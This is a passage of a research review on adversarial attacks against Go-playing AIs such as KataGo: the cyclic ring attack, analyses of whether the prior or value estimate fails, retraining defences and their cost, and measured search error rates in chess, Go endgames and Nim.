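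He then gave JBXKata005 three, five and nine handicap stones, which are free moves at the start of the game, and won every time. A human professional with a nine-stone handicap would be almost certain to beat any opponent, human or computer. Two of Pelrine's games followed much the same plan as the adversary's game above, but were faster:

| Stage | Adversary against KataGo, 1,600 visits | Pelrine against KataGo, 100,000 visits | Pelrine against JBXKata005, nine handicap stones |
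|---|---|---|---|
| Inner group | begun at move 20 | in place by move 36 | in place by move 38 |
| Ring surrounded | between moves 74 and 189 | by move 122 | by move 141, with gaps |
| End | capture certain after move 189 | KataGo resigns at move 210 | JBXKata005 resigns at move 227 |

In the handicap game, JBXKata005 could still have easily saved its stones after Pelrine surrounded them, either by making a living group inside the encirclement or by capturing key surrounding stones.

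Pelrine's wins are stronger evidence of a general flaw than the adversary's. The adversary could query KataGo's network millions of times, so it might have found particular arrangements of stones that the network happened to misjudge. Pelrine used none of the network's outputs and had to adapt the plan to whatever his opponent played, so the weakness must cover a broad class of positions. Programs that trained separately must also share it, since other players have used the cyclic attack to beat the strong programs ELF OpenGo, Sai and Fine Art. Wang and colleagues warn that an attacker could develop an exploit on a public program and then use it against a private one.

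## Is the fault in the suggested moves or in the evaluation of positions?

KataGo kept losing rings that a beginner could have saved, and this could happen in two ways. The policy prior may give the saving move so little probability that the search hardly tries it. Or the value estimate may rate the doomed ring as safe, so that the saving move scores no better than other moves when the search tries it. These causes are easy to confuse because in both cases the program spends few visits on the right move.

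### What each fault would do to a search

Suppose KataGo has one move that saves the ring, with a prior of 1 percent, and every other move loses. The search gets 4,096 visits.

If the prior is wrong but the value estimate is right, the network evaluates the positions after the other moves at about −0.95, and the program's estimated chance of winning falls to about 2.5 percent. By the first-visit formula, KataGo tries the saving move after about 330 visits. That move is evaluated at about +0.95, receives nearly all the remaining visits, and gets played. If its prior were 0.1 percent, the first try would take about 33,000 visits, and the program would miss the move and lose, but its estimated chance of winning would be close to zero.

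If the value estimate is wrong, the network rates every resulting position at about +0.98, a 99 percent chance of winning. No move looks better than another, so the visits follow the prior and the saving move gets about 41 of the 4,096. The program plays a different move and still evaluates its position as winning. More search changes little until it reaches positions where the ring has been captured or the network evaluates the danger correctly.

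A low visit count on the saving move therefore fits both explanations. Other measurements would separate them:

| Test | If the prior is at fault | If the value estimate is at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Win-rate estimate after the program misses its last chance | Falls almost at once | Stays high until shortly before the capture |
| Network's value after the saving move, against its value after a losing move | Much higher | About the same |
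| Changing a stone so that the ring no longer closes, with the best move unchanged | Little change in value | Large change in value |
| Giving every move at the root an equal prior | The search finds the saving move | The search still finds no difference between the moves |

### Confidence in lost positions

Without search, KataGo chooses its moves from the prior alone and does not use the value estimate. It lost all 1,048 games it played this way, which shows that the prior fails. Search is supposed to correct a bad prior, so the harder question is why it didn't.

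Wang and colleagues report that the victim typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, and often did not predict a loss until one move before the capture. Most of that confidence is weak evidence of a wrong evaluation, because the victim is winning, provided it goes on to play correctly, until it misses its last chance to save the ring.

The moves after KataGo's last chance to win are more informative. In 25 games that the adversary won against KataGo with a modest search, the researchers found that the last move at which KataGo could still have won came an average of 6.4 moves before the capture. In 25 wins against KataGo with 10 million visits, the average was 8.4 moves. If KataGo usually detected the capture only one move ahead, it gave itself a high chance of winning for several moves after the position was lost. In one of Pelrine's games against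 JBXKata005, the ring was beyond saving at move 189, but the program did not resign until move 237, after the capture. A program with a sound evaluation and a bad prior would have lowered its estimated chance of winning much sooner.

Very long searches support the same conclusion. Wang and colleagues reran KataGo with 1 billion visits on five positions from games it had lost at 1 million visits per move, and it still chose a losing move in all five. By the formula for the smallest prior a budget can reach, a search of that length tries every move with a prior above about 0.0006 percent, so a low prior on the saving move is unlikely to explain all five failures.

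Priors deeper in the tree may still have contributed. To discover that KataGo's other moves lose, the search has to follow the adversary's plan through to the capture, which may be eight moves away. KataGo's network also supplies the priors for the adversary's moves in that search, and a network that rates the ring as safe probably gives low priors to the moves that close in on it. By the earlier calculation, a billion visits are too few to search a line that needs three moves with priors of 1 percent. The wrong evaluation would then cause the mistake, and the low priors would keep the search from finding the sequence that shows the evaluation is wrong.

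### The same position with the ring broken

David Wu tested the role of the ring by editing positions that KataGo misjudged. In an online discussion of the attack, he reported that the misjudgment went away when he broke the ring, even if the inner group stayed surrounded. When the surrounding chain linked back to itself, he found that KataGo misjudged it whether its liberties lay outside it or were shared with the inner group.

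Wang and colleagues made pairs of positions that differed only by the smallest change they could find, such as swapping the colour of one stone or moving a stone by one point. In each pair, the same moves were best, the same groups lived or died, and the score changed by at most a point. Yet in the two pairs where the ring was doomed, many KataGo networks evaluated the closed ring and the broken ring very differently. The networks were run without search, so the difference came from the networks themselves.

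They then compared the network's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer on the way to its outputs. KataGo's network has about 40 main layers, and each layer in the version they studied has 256 channels. A channel is a grid of 19 × 19 numbers, one for each point on the board. They made two comparisons:

- **Closed ring against broken ring, in the same network.** At layer 26, two or three channels differed across the whole board. The same channels stood out in a hand-built position and in one from a real game. They stood out more faintly when the ring was safe, and not at all in a control pair where the ring was already broken and the researchers moved an irrelevant stone.
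- **An older network against a newer one, on the same ring.** The newer network had trained on some ring positions. The same channels at layer 26 differed most clearly, which links them to the weakness.

Layer 26 is probably not where the error starts. The researchers found little difference between the older and newer networks up to about layer 11, and a pronounced one from around layer 21. They say the channels at layer 26 "may not be the root cause". The analysis is also correlational and covers only a handful of positions. The researchers suggest intervening on these channels, but they didn't report testing whether changing them changes the evaluation.

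The result still bears on whether the fault lies in the prior or the value, because the network computes both through the same layers and splits into separate policy and value parts only at the end. If it already represents a closed ring wrongly at layer 26, the value estimate will be too high and the prior will give little weight to defending a group that seems safe.

### A local rule for counting liberties

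Wu suggests that a network could come to misjudge rings because of how it learned to count liberties. Convolutional layers pass information only between neighbouring points, so in his account the network learned to count by passing totals along a chain. For example, a stone that receives a count of 3 from its eastern neighbour and has one liberty of its own passes 4 to the west. It does the same in the other direction, and the two totals together give the count for the whole group.

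In a chain with ends, this works because each message starts at one end and stops at the other. In a ring, the messages keep circulating and count the same liberties again. If a ring of 20 stones has five liberties spread evenly around it, the messages arriving at a stone from both directions have covered the ring once after about 10 steps, and the total is about 5. After 20 steps they have covered it twice and the total is 10. After 40 steps it is 20, and a group close to capture looks very safe. To avoid this, the network would have to track which liberty each count came from, which takes a more complex procedure and more of its capacity.

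Training gives it little reason to learn that procedure. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, are common, and a few layers are enough to recognise them. Wu estimates that large rings that aren't already safe for other reasons occur in fewer than 0.1 percent of games. In professional Go, a notable case arises only every few years and usually makes the news. The simple rule is therefore right more than 99.9 percent of the time. Wu was over 70 percent confident that this account is broadly correct, but said the details could be wrong.

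Wang and colleagues note that a hard-coded algorithm supplies liberty counts as an input to KataGo's network. A plain miscount is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. The network may instead use a similar procedure for something its inputs don't include, such as how many moves the opponent needs to capture a group once both sides respond.

In an interview for the *All Things Go* podcast, which Go Magic published in edited form, Wu describes a second rule that works for ordinary groups but fails for rings. An eye away from the edge of the board is usually false (it won't keep the group alive) if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonal to it. Normally the opponent can then cut off and capture some of the stones around the eye. In a ring, those stones are also connected around the ring, so a group with two seemingly false eyes can live. Go players call this shape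 the two-headed dragon. A network using the eye rule would evaluate a living ring as dead, the opposite of the mistake in the attack.

Wu also says in the interview that people are not entirely sure why networks make these mistakes. Little later work seems to have examined KataGo's internals to find out. In the discussion where Wu set out his hypothesis, a researcher who had studied the internals of Leela Zero mentioned a group that had looked at a problem related to liberty counting but had made little progress. She thought getting a rough idea of why the attack works would probably not be hard, but she hadn't studied it herself.

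### Programs that can compare distant parts of the board

If the problem comes from passing information between neighbours, a network that compares distant points directly might not have it. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this by replacing KataGo's convolutional layers with a vision transformer. The transformer divides the board into patches of 2 × 2 points and lets every patch draw on every other patch in each layer. The new network had the same inputs and the same policy and value outputs as KataGo, and it learned from games it played against itself.

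The transformer program was weaker than KataGo for the same amount of computation, but the researchers estimate that it matched top human professionals with 32,768 visits per move and surpassed them with 65,536. It won two of three games against professional players. The original cyclic adversary, trained only against KataGo, won 2.5 percent of games when the transformer had 512 visits. After further training against the transformer, the adversary won 78 percent of games at 65,536 visits, still by capturing rings.

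As a control, the experiment included a smaller convolutional program trained with a similar recipe. It was also highly vulnerable to the adversary retuned against the transformer, so the flaw that adversary exploits isn't peculiar to transformers. Both programs became vulnerable to the original adversary early in training, and more so as they got stronger. The convolutional program became vulnerable at a lower playing strength, which the researchers take as a sign that transformers may be slightly more robust.

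Another result suggests that one network can pass the weakness to the next through training data. The researchers started with a 4-layer transformer and twice replaced it with a larger one, which first trained on games the smaller ones had played. Vulnerability to the adversary fell at each switch, because the new network started from random parameters, then rose quickly as it trained on the old games. The new network may have learned specific misjudgments from those games, or the games may have contained too few rings for any network to learn the correct rule.

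The retuned adversary also beat the transformer on 13 × 13 boards, and Tseng and colleagues constructed an 11 × 11 ring position that the transformer misjudged with 512 visits. These results are evidence against the idea that 16 layers are too few for it to work out whether a ring is safe. If that were the problem, it should do better on small boards, where there is less to take in. However, the 11 × 11 result is a single hand-built position, and it concerns the transformer, not KataGo's standard network. Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution is not the cause of the weakness, although they don't rule out that a much deeper transformer or some other design would remove it. They consider self-play training a likely remaining cause, since a program that only plays itself may never have to learn how rings work.

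This result counts against the strict version of Wu's hypothesis, in which convolution forces the network into the wrong rule, but it is compatible with a looser one. A transformer can also learn a shortcut that works in nearly all its games, and training gives it equally little pressure to replace that shortcut. Before the experiment, Wu wrote that he had no idea whether a transformer would do better. The adversary is also a convolutional network, much smaller than KataGo, yet its predictions of the game's result were steadier and less overconfident. This hints that convolution isn't the whole problem. However, the adversary trained on games full of rings, and it predicts whether KataGo will fall into the trap, which is easier than judging a ring in general.

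Combining the two designs helps more. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) introduces ResTNet, which repeats a pattern of two convolutional blocks followed by one transformer block. In positions with rings, its mean squared error was 1.07, compared with 2.58 for the baseline network. Its average probability of falling to the cyclic attack was 23.91 percent, compared with 70.44 percent for the baseline. It predicted ladder outcomes correctly 80.01 percent of the time, up from 59.15 percent. Ladders, like rings, depend on distant stones, so the gains suggest that an architecture limited to local steps makes such patterns harder to learn.

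But the remaining error is large. If the network predicts outcomes on the usual scale from −1 to +1, rating every position 0, or even, would give an error of 1. ResTNet's 1.07 is slightly worse. The baseline's 2.58 means that it was typically off by about 1.6, as when it gives +0.6 to a lost position. The improvement therefore took the network from being confidently wrong to being about as useful as rating every position even.

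The 23.91 percent figure may also be too optimistic, since it comes from an attack developed against KataGo. The transformer program lost only 2.5 percent of games to that kind of attack but 78 percent to a retuned one, and ResTNet's tests don't appear to include a retuned attack. Tseng and colleagues add that ResTNet learned from games played by other programs and humans, not from self-play, so its results provide little evidence about whether self-play is to blame.

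### How much of this concerns the policy prior

The most direct test would replace the network's prior with equal probabilities and leave the value estimate unchanged. The published analyses of the attack don't appear to include this test. If the priors were equal throughout the tree, the search would be too shallow to reach the capture whatever the cause of the mistake, because 200 legal moves per turn give 64 trillion sequences of six moves. Using equal priors only at the root, with the network's priors below it, would show whether the saving move needed more search.

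An even simpler test would be to play the saving move and the losing move by hand and compare the network's values for the two resulting positions. Wang and colleagues had already selected suitable positions, each with a clear right move and a clear wrong one, but they report which move the search ranked first, not how the network valued each.

Other evidence shows that both the policy and value predictions are wrong but doesn't separate their effects. Wu found that the policy and value predictions of Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, another independent version of AlphaZero, badly misjudged ring positions, as KataGo's did. When KataGo's training began to include ring positions, both its policy and value predictions changed dramatically within two months. Comparing the old and new networks therefore can't show which change mattered more, but testing a hybrid that takes its priors from one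 network and its value estimates from the other could.

Either an accurate prior or accurate evaluations might have saved KataGo. With accurate evaluations, a search of 4,096 visits would reach any saving move with a prior above about 0.3 percent and then switch to it. With an accurate prior and a mistaken evaluation, the visits would follow the prior, and the program would save the ring even though it evaluated the ring as safe. This seems to be how the early KataGo network often survived the attack by playing unnecessary defensive moves. KataGo's strongest network lost because its prior and its evaluations failed in the same positions, as expected if they share a faulty representation of rings.

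The attack is therefore strong evidence that search inherits the errors of a learned evaluation, but weaker evidence that a low prior by itself keeps a long search from finding good moves. The arithmetic of first visits and KataGo's trouble with the surprising moves in Igo Hatsuyoron 120 support the second claim better, although wrong evaluations also contributed to that trouble.

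## Does retraining on the attacks remove the weakness?

KataGo misjudges rings at least partly because ordinary self-play seldom produces them, so an obvious remedy is to train on them. KataGo's developers did this by starting some self-play games from ring positions. Tseng and colleagues went further and trained a copy of KataGo against its attacker for nine rounds. Both defences stopped the attacks they trained on, but attackers trained against the improved networks then beat both networks. Most of the new attacks still captured rings, in shapes that humans find about as easy to defend against as the old ones.

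### Starting games from ring positions

In December 2022, KataGo's official training run began playing 0.08 percent of its self-play games from hand-written positions based on the adversary's strategy. The unusual moves are already on the board, as in the games that started partway through Igo Hatsuyoron 120, so the network can learn how they turn out without having to find them.

This share is small, but large unsafe rings are rare in ordinary games. If they occur in fewer than 0.1 percent of those games, as Wu estimated, the extra games raised the number of such rings by at least 80 percent. Go players online found other ring positions that KataGo misjudged, and the developers added those too, bringing the share to a few tenths of a percent.

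The original adversary's win rate fell sharply only after the network had trained for several hundred million steps. *Early adversarial training*, a page on the attack researchers' website, reports that KataGo's May 2023 network, playing without any search, beat the original adversary in 1,882 of 2,000 games (94.1 percent), whereas the undefended network had lost every game. According to Tseng and colleagues, by December 2023 KataGo never lost to the original adversary.

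The researchers then resumed the adversary's training against the improved networks. After 168 million more steps, it won 188 of 400 games (47 percent) against the May 2023 network with 4,096 visits. It still captured rings, but it now built them along the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner. Against the December 2023 network, also with 4,096 visits, a further retrained adversary won 65 percent of games. That adversary had trained against a succession of KataGo versions released between August and December.

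The attack formed nearly the same shape inside the ring in every game. Tseng and colleagues suspect that KataGo's extra training had blocked many other shapes and left a narrower attack. This fits Pelrine's experience of needing more than 20 attempts to copy the attack by hand against KataGo at 512 visits. *Positional adversarial training*, another page on the researchers' website, suggests that the last threat before the capture must not appear to endanger the ring. In Pelrine's winning game, that threat was also a valuable capture of some nearby stones.

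### The gift attack

To look for other kinds of attack, the researchers trained an early version of the original adversary, from before it had settled on rings, against the December 2023 network. This adversary found a weakness unrelated to rings, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and a rule of Go prevents it from repairing the damage.

The rule, called superko, forbids any move that recreates an earlier board position, so that players can't capture back and forth forever. Imagine three points in a row with a KataGo stone on the middle one and the outer two empty. The gift works like this:

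1. KataGo adds a stone at one end, which gives it a pair of stones with one liberty left.
2. The adversary plays at the other end and captures both.
3. KataGo would now like to play in the middle again and capture the stone that took them. But that would leave one KataGo stone in the middle and two empty ends, exactly as before the gift, so superko forbids it.
4. The adversary uses the time to complete a second eye, which saves a group that should have died.

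The gift would be pointless even without superko, because the recapture would restore the old position with the adversary to move, as if KataGo had passed. KataGo also had the information it needed to account for superko. It had trained with the rule, and its network receives an input that marks the moves the rule forbids.

In one game described on the researchers' website, KataGo's estimated chance of winning was 98 percent by move 24. It first offered a gift of two stones at move 206, when doing so was still harmless. At move 263, the adversary formed an eye at the top of the board, after which any further gift there would be disastrous. KataGo offered one at move 344, and the adversary had saved its group by move 347. KataGo still seemed to be ahead, but it repeated the mistake on the left side at move 366 and lost by 10.5 points.

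The gift adversary won 91 percent of games when KataGo used 512 visits, but the ring attacks did better against longer searches. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' summary of the work, Wu called the gift a blind spot of both the policy and the value outputs that is only two or three moves deep, so a search that looks a few moves past the gift should reveal the loss. Pelrine won with the gift attack when KataGo used a single visit, but failed in several attempts at 256 and 512 visits. He set up the positions easily, but KataGo didn't offer the stones.

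After the researchers told Wu about the weakness, he found that older KataGo networks misjudged the same positions, so it wasn't a side effect of training on rings. The older networks shared the weakness even though the adversary did poorly against many of them.

Training this adversary also showed that a new attack can take careful work to develop. After about 220 million steps, it had learned to prolong games with repeated captures until they reached the 900-move limit, where the program scored the unfinished board. The researchers first counted such games as losses for the adversary, which cut their share from 59 to 22 percent. They then penalized these games more heavily than any normal loss, and the adversary stopped prolonging games this way.

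### A patch and a larger ring

In February 2024, Wu added positions from the gift adversary and the latest ring adversary to KataGo's training. This worked faster than the first round of ring training. Against the network of May 2024, the gift adversary won none of 200 games at 512 visits, down from a 91 percent win rate, and the ring adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65 percent to 3 percent.

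The researchers then trained another ring adversary against the May 2024 network, starting from the one they had tuned a year earlier. Training took 293 GPU-days, where one GPU-day is a day of work on one V100 graphics processor. The new adversary won 75 percent of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits and more than half when KataGo used 16 times as much search. Its rings were larger and more elongated than before. Its win rate was still rising when the researchers stopped the training, because games against long searches had come to require a lot of computation.

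This adversary also beat older KataGo networks that it had never trained against. With 65,536 visits, the December 2023 network lost 35 percent of games to it, compared with 27 percent to the adversary trained against networks of that period. KataGo was therefore already vulnerable to the larger ring before the February patch, which did not cover it. Humans can use this variant too, as Pelrine did when he beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits after only two failed attempts.

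### Nine rounds of attack and defence

A few tenths of a percent is a small amount, and KataGo's developers had to protect its ordinary strength. Tseng and colleagues cared more about robustness. They trained the 2022 KataGo network against the original adversary, which had beaten it. They then froze the improved network, trained the adversary to beat it, and repeated the cycle nine times.

The defender played 18 percent of its games against the frozen adversary and the rest against itself. It learned from both players' moves in self-play but only from its own moves against the adversary, so attack games supplied roughly 10 percent of its policy data. Early experiments had suggested that this share was enough to stop an attack quickly without harming normal play.

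Normal play got worse after the retraining. With 4,096 visits each, the original network won 66 percent of games against the final defender, a gap of about 115 Elo points. The attack games may not be the only cause, because the researchers also switched off several of KataGo's usual training features, including handicap games and varied starting positions.

In each round, the defender, using 256 visits, soon won more than 95 percent of its games against its training adversary. In the first round, its win rate stopped rising after 14 GPU-days, but the researchers continued training to 61 GPU-days in the hope of reaching 100 percent. The defenders rarely reached it, although the adversary's play was weak. They also stayed vulnerable with very little search. In the ninth round, the defender's win rate with 8 visits rose from 49 to 74 percent.

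Each defender beat the adversaries from all earlier rounds, which the researchers attribute to the games from those rounds still being in the training data. But the adversaries kept finding new versions of the ring, changing its size and position, the stones around it, and especially the shape of the group inside. To a human these differences are subtle and barely affect how hard the position is to defend, but a defender that had learned to handle one version often failed against the next.

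In three of the later rounds, the adversary made little progress. The researchers think these adversaries got stuck in training, rather than that the defender had become robust, because the ninth adversary also beat the defenders from those rounds. The ninth adversary builds a small diamond of four stones and lets KataGo enclose it. It won 59 percent of games against the final defender at 4,096 visits and 42 percent at 65,536.

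### Attackers that had not seen the earlier rounds

The ninth adversary had trained alongside the defender through every round, an advantage that a real attacker may not have. So Tseng and colleagues also trained two new adversaries against only the final defender.

One adversary started from the same early version of the original adversary that led to the gift attack, so it did not already build rings, but it learned to. It won 81 percent of games when the defender used 512 visits. The page *Iterated adversarial training* describes a game in which it lures KataGo into linking stones by bamboo joints, two parallel pairs of stones with a gap between them. Bamboo joints are normally strong because if the opponent plays one point in the gap, the defender can connect at the other. By move 102, they form part of a large ring. The adversary spends more than 100 moves surrounding it, and leaves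 many of its own stones where KataGo could capture them immediately. At move 217 it threatens to split the joints. KataGo connects at moves 218 and 220, and each connection costs the ring liberties. It makes a final mistake at move 222 and loses the whole ring on the next move. A human would only have to avoid filling the ring's last liberty, for example by capturing some of the exposed stones.

The other new adversary started from the finished original adversary and learned to pass several times at the start of the game, placing its first stone at move 9. It won 91.5 percent of games at 512 visits. The researchers aren't sure how the passing helps. KataGo defeats this adversary under a different setting, which lets KataGo end the game by passing in reply, but the researchers expect that training with that setting would have produced a different attack.

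At 4,096 visits, the two adversaries won only 4 and 5 percent of games, whereas the original adversary had won 97 percent against the undefended network. The nine rounds therefore protected against a new attacker when the defender searched long enough, but gave little protection with short searches. After about 500 GPU-days, the first of the two adversaries was winning more than 60 percent of games at 256 visits, which was sooner than the original adversary had learned to beat the undefended KataGo.

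### What attack and defence cost

The table shows the compute used to train each attacker and each defended network. An attacker's figure includes the compute for all the earlier adversaries it was trained from, back to the first random network.

| Defended network | Attack | Attacker's training, as a share of the defender's | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Ring on the side | 13% | 47% at 4,096 visits |
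| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 6% | 91% at 512 visits |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring with a fixed inner shape | 13% | 65% at 4,096 visits |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 9% | 75% at 4,096 visits |
| After nine rounds | Ninth adversary | 26% | 59% at 4,096 visits |
| After nine rounds | Ring with bamboo joints | 5% | 81% at 512 visits |
| After nine rounds | Passing at the start | 9% | 91% at 512 visits |

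These shares include the computation the defender used to learn Go, which was most of its total. In the nine rounds when the two sides trained in response to each other, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defenders. Any particular attack takes little computation to stop once it is known.

The defender has to cover every variant, because the attacker needs only one that still works. Wu, in the same comment on *Beyond the Board*, gives a plausible reason why there are so many variants. Fights between large groups take an enormous number of forms, and self-play explores the ordinary ones reasonably well. What the network learns from them doesn't carry over well enough to rings, so many flaws remain. An adversary probably finds one or two of these and specialises in them without discovering the rest. The larger ring fits this account, since it also worked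 against networks trained before the February patch.

A human doesn't need such a list of cases. Against the larger ring and the ninth adversary's ring, for example, a player can capture the group inside before the ring itself is captured. Tseng and colleagues use this human ability to define "human robustness". A program lacks it if an ordinarily skilled person, taking over for a few moves at some point in a game, would reliably get a much better result. All the defended networks lack it, because amateurs can defend against the attacks nearly every time.

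Despite this failure to generalise, the network might still be able to learn rings from a larger or more varied set of examples. KataGo learned many of the unusual tactics in Igo Hatsuyoron 120 when most of its games started there, but that was only one problem. Attack games made up a much larger share of the nine rounds than of KataGo's official run, but they came from a single line of adversaries, each developed from the previous one, so more games of the same kind might not have helped much.

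### Remedies that nobody seems to have tried on Go

Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might protect a program fully, but producing those attacks takes a lot of computation. They suggest less demanding methods such as latent adversarial training, which disturbs the network's internal activations directly, without having to find a sequence of moves that causes the failure.

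They also propose methods from research on multiplayer games. Policy-space response oracles, introduced in 2017, keep a growing population of players and train each new one against a mixture of the others. DeepNash, a program that DeepMind described in 2022, learned the board game Stratego by aiming for an approximate Nash equilibrium, a strategy that an opponent can't exploit. Such methods might find ring attacks and train a player to resist them without anyone identifying the attacks first. The nine rounds already resemble a population in one respect, because the defender kept learning from its games against earlier adversaries. A more varied population could help if its members discovered different attacks, but it would multiply the part of the process that takes the most compute.

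Another option is to let the defender keep learning while an attacker trains against it. All the attacks described here relied on a frozen defender, which gave the attacker time to specialise.

No published work appears to have tested any of these methods against a newly trained attacker in full-size Go. In a related experiment, Zahavy and colleagues trained a diverse team of chess programs, but they measured playing strength and puzzle solving, so the results don't show whether such a team is harder to exploit.

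### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

KataGo has changed a great deal since these tests. The May 2024 network was soon surpassed by a series of larger networks, the first of which came out that same month. Tseng and colleagues didn't attack that larger network because their modified version of KataGo would have needed extra engineering work to run it.

KataGo's training log lists several stronger networks since then. In March 2026, a contributor released a network trained mostly on the project's public data with a new training algorithm. A larger network took over self-play in April. The project began switching self-play to transformers in August, and its highest-rated network in September was a transformer. By then, the project had collected about 106 million training games. It also reported that training problems had probably made the transformers weaker than they should be.

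The log gives no results for ring positions in 2025 or 2026. Its Elo ratings don't show whether the weakness remains, because they come only from games between KataGo networks. The project includes a variety of networks to limit rock-paper-scissors effects, but a weakness that all of them share and none has learned to exploit would hardly affect the ratings. The switch to transformers isn't evidence that the weakness is gone either, since the transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained also lost to a retuned ring attack. That transformer was much weaker than the current networks, though, and hadn't trained on ring positions.

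A match in July 2026 doesn't settle whether retraining removes the weakness. International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* (2026) reports that Shin won two of three games with a two-stone handicap in his favour. In the deciding game he avoided complicated fighting and built territory along two sides of the board instead of setting up a ring. Shin said before the match that beating such a program without a handicap was currently impossible. Pelrine has beaten a KataGo program while giving it handicap stones, but those wins depended on rings, and all his published wins are against networks from 2023 or earlier.

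Nobody appears to have published an adversary trained against KataGo's 2025 or 2026 networks, or a systematic test by human players of how those networks handle rings. Running the existing adversaries against them unchanged would take little compute, but a low win rate would be weak evidence that the weakness is gone, because every earlier defence also stopped the attacks it had trained on. A meaningful test would resume an adversary's training against the current network, as researchers did successfully in 2024 with 293 GPU-days of compute.

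## How often does guided search go wrong when nobody is exploiting it?

An adversary trains for a long time to find the positions its victim handles worst, so its win rate is a poor guide to how often a guided search errs in ordinary use. Measuring that rate requires positions where the right move is known. According to a 2024 University of Alberta talk, neither humans nor computers know perfect play in the openings and middle games of chess and Go, but exact answers exist for some endgames and for a few simple games such as Nim.

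### Chess with a known answer

Chess endgame tables give the outcome under perfect play of every position with only a few pieces. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, checked the moves of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, against these tables. The test covered every position in nine types of three- and four-piece endings where the player could throw away a win or a draw, about 20.7 million in all. A move counted as a mistake only if it made the outcome worse, not if it merely delayed a win.

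| Network | Mistakes without search | Mistakes with 400 visits | Share of mistakes that search removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 47,586 (0.23%) | 714 (0.003%) | 98.5% |
| Weak, after 60 training updates | 2,062,448 (10%) | 171,949 (0.8%) | 91.7% |

With the strong network, the search went wrong in about one in 29,000 positions. It corrected a larger share of the strong network's mistakes than of the weak one's, as expected if the search relies on the network's value estimates to recognise a better move.

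Endings with a king and pawn on each side made up 23 percent of the positions but 59 percent of the 714 remaining mistakes. In queen-against-rook endings, the search corrected every mistake when the result was only a few moves away and erred only when it was far off. The network by itself also did worse in the rarer kinds of position. Among queen-against-rook positions, it made mistakes in about 2 percent of the drawn ones, which are uncommon, and about 0.15 percent of the won ones. Haque and colleagues didn't count how often each kind of position came up in self-play, so they couldn't confirm that too little training on the rarer ones was the reason.

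A short search sometimes chose a worse move than the network did without search. In one position the network gave a winning pawn move a prior of 35.6 percent and a king move that only draws 34.8 percent, so without search it played the pawn move. But its value estimate was slightly higher after the king move, and searches of up to 1,600 visits chose it. At about 2,200 visits the tree was deep enough to confirm the win, and from 2,700 the program played the pawn move. In another position the prior was slightly higher for a queen move that only draws, but the value estimate was 0.35 after the winning move and 0.01 after the queen move, and the search switched to the winning move within a few visits.

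Outside the endgame tables, the evidence comes from single positions. *Impartial Games* (Zhou and Riis, 2022) describes one from a game between Leela Chess Zero and Stockfish in which White can force checkmate in five moves. Leela's network gave the right first move a prior of 16.5 percent, high enough for any search to try it at once, but the program hadn't found the mate after more than a million visits. A conventional chess search would typically find it almost instantly. *Chess AI* (2021) reports a similar failure on a composed puzzle. After 60 million positions, Leela had spent 92.5 percent of its search on a wrong first move with a prior of 15.8 percent, and 7.4 percent on the right one, whose prior was also 7.4 percent. The solution includes a sacrifice by the side already behind in material, so the line looks bad until the search reaches the checkmate.

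### Go endgames against an exact solver

Late in a game of Go, most of the board is settled and a few separate areas are still worth small amounts. A solver can analyse each area by itself and combine the results, even when the full solution is more than 60 moves long. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) used such a solver to check KataGo's moves. The hardest test was 22 problems from a 1994 book on the mathematics of Go endgames. In each, White moves first and wins by half a point with perfect play. The solver also played out several of these problems perfectly, which gave 126 more positions, and removing areas from one large problem gave 371 easier ones.

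The table gives the share of wrong moves, averaged over five runs. The strong network has 18 blocks of layers and the weak one has 6.

| Positions | Weak, no search | Weak, 100 visits | Strong, no search | Strong, 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 composed problems | 60% | 56% | 42% | 26% |
| 126 from perfect games | 22% | 16% | 5.7% | 1.7% |
| 371 simplified | 4.2% | 2.6% | 0.4% | 0.3% |

The composed problems usually have only one or two winning moves, while the others often have four to ten, which explains part of the gap. The half-point margin also makes these problems less forgiving than normal play, where a leading player can usually make a small mistake and still win. Husna and Müller found that KataGo often chose a simple capture over a slightly larger gain in a long corridor. In the positions from perfect games where the solver could identify a single largest gain, the strong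 network chose it 82 percent of the time and chose a winning move 93 percent of the time.

They then lengthened the search in steps, up to 102,400 visits. The weak network rose steadily to about 60 percent correct on the composed problems. The strong network improved at first and then got worse. With only 22 problems, one problem more or less changes the result by 4.5 percentage points, so the decline alone is thin evidence, but two of the problems show how it can happen:

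- One has a single winning move. KataGo put its chance of winning below 40 percent after every move, including that one, and after 25,600 visits it was spending almost all its visits on a losing move. That move had started with a low prior. The search had overturned the prior as it is meant to, but in favour of a mistake.
- In the other, KataGo began choosing a winning move after 1,600 visits and switched to a losing one in longer searches. It rated the winning and losing moves alike as good, so extra visits had little to separate them.

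Husna and Müller also had KataGo, at 500 visits per move, play against the solver. KataGo kept its win in 90.8 percent of the games that started from the 126 positions and in all the games that started from the simplified positions. Small error rates add up over a game against a perfect opponent. If a program errs on 1.7 percent of its moves and the errors are independent, it makes at least one error in about 10 percent of six-move stretches.

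### Nim, where the right move follows a formula

In Nim, players take turns removing one or more counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Players can find the right move by writing each heap's size in binary and counting the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player to move loses against perfect play, because any move makes at least one count odd and the opponent can then make them all even again.

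In binary, heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 are 0001, 0011, 0101, 0111 and 1001. The first and last columns contain an odd number of ones, and the middle two contain an even number. The winning move is to take all nine counters from the last heap, which leaves an even number of ones in every column.

Zhou and Riis trained small AlphaZero-style programs on Nim with five, six and seven heaps, and compared their outputs with the formula for perfect play. The network's value estimate picked the right winner in about 90 percent of positions with five heaps and a little over 60 percent with six. With seven, it was about as accurate as a coin toss, and the policy prior was hardly better than choosing moves at random. The training loss kept falling in all three cases because the network was learning to fit the searches and results of its own games.

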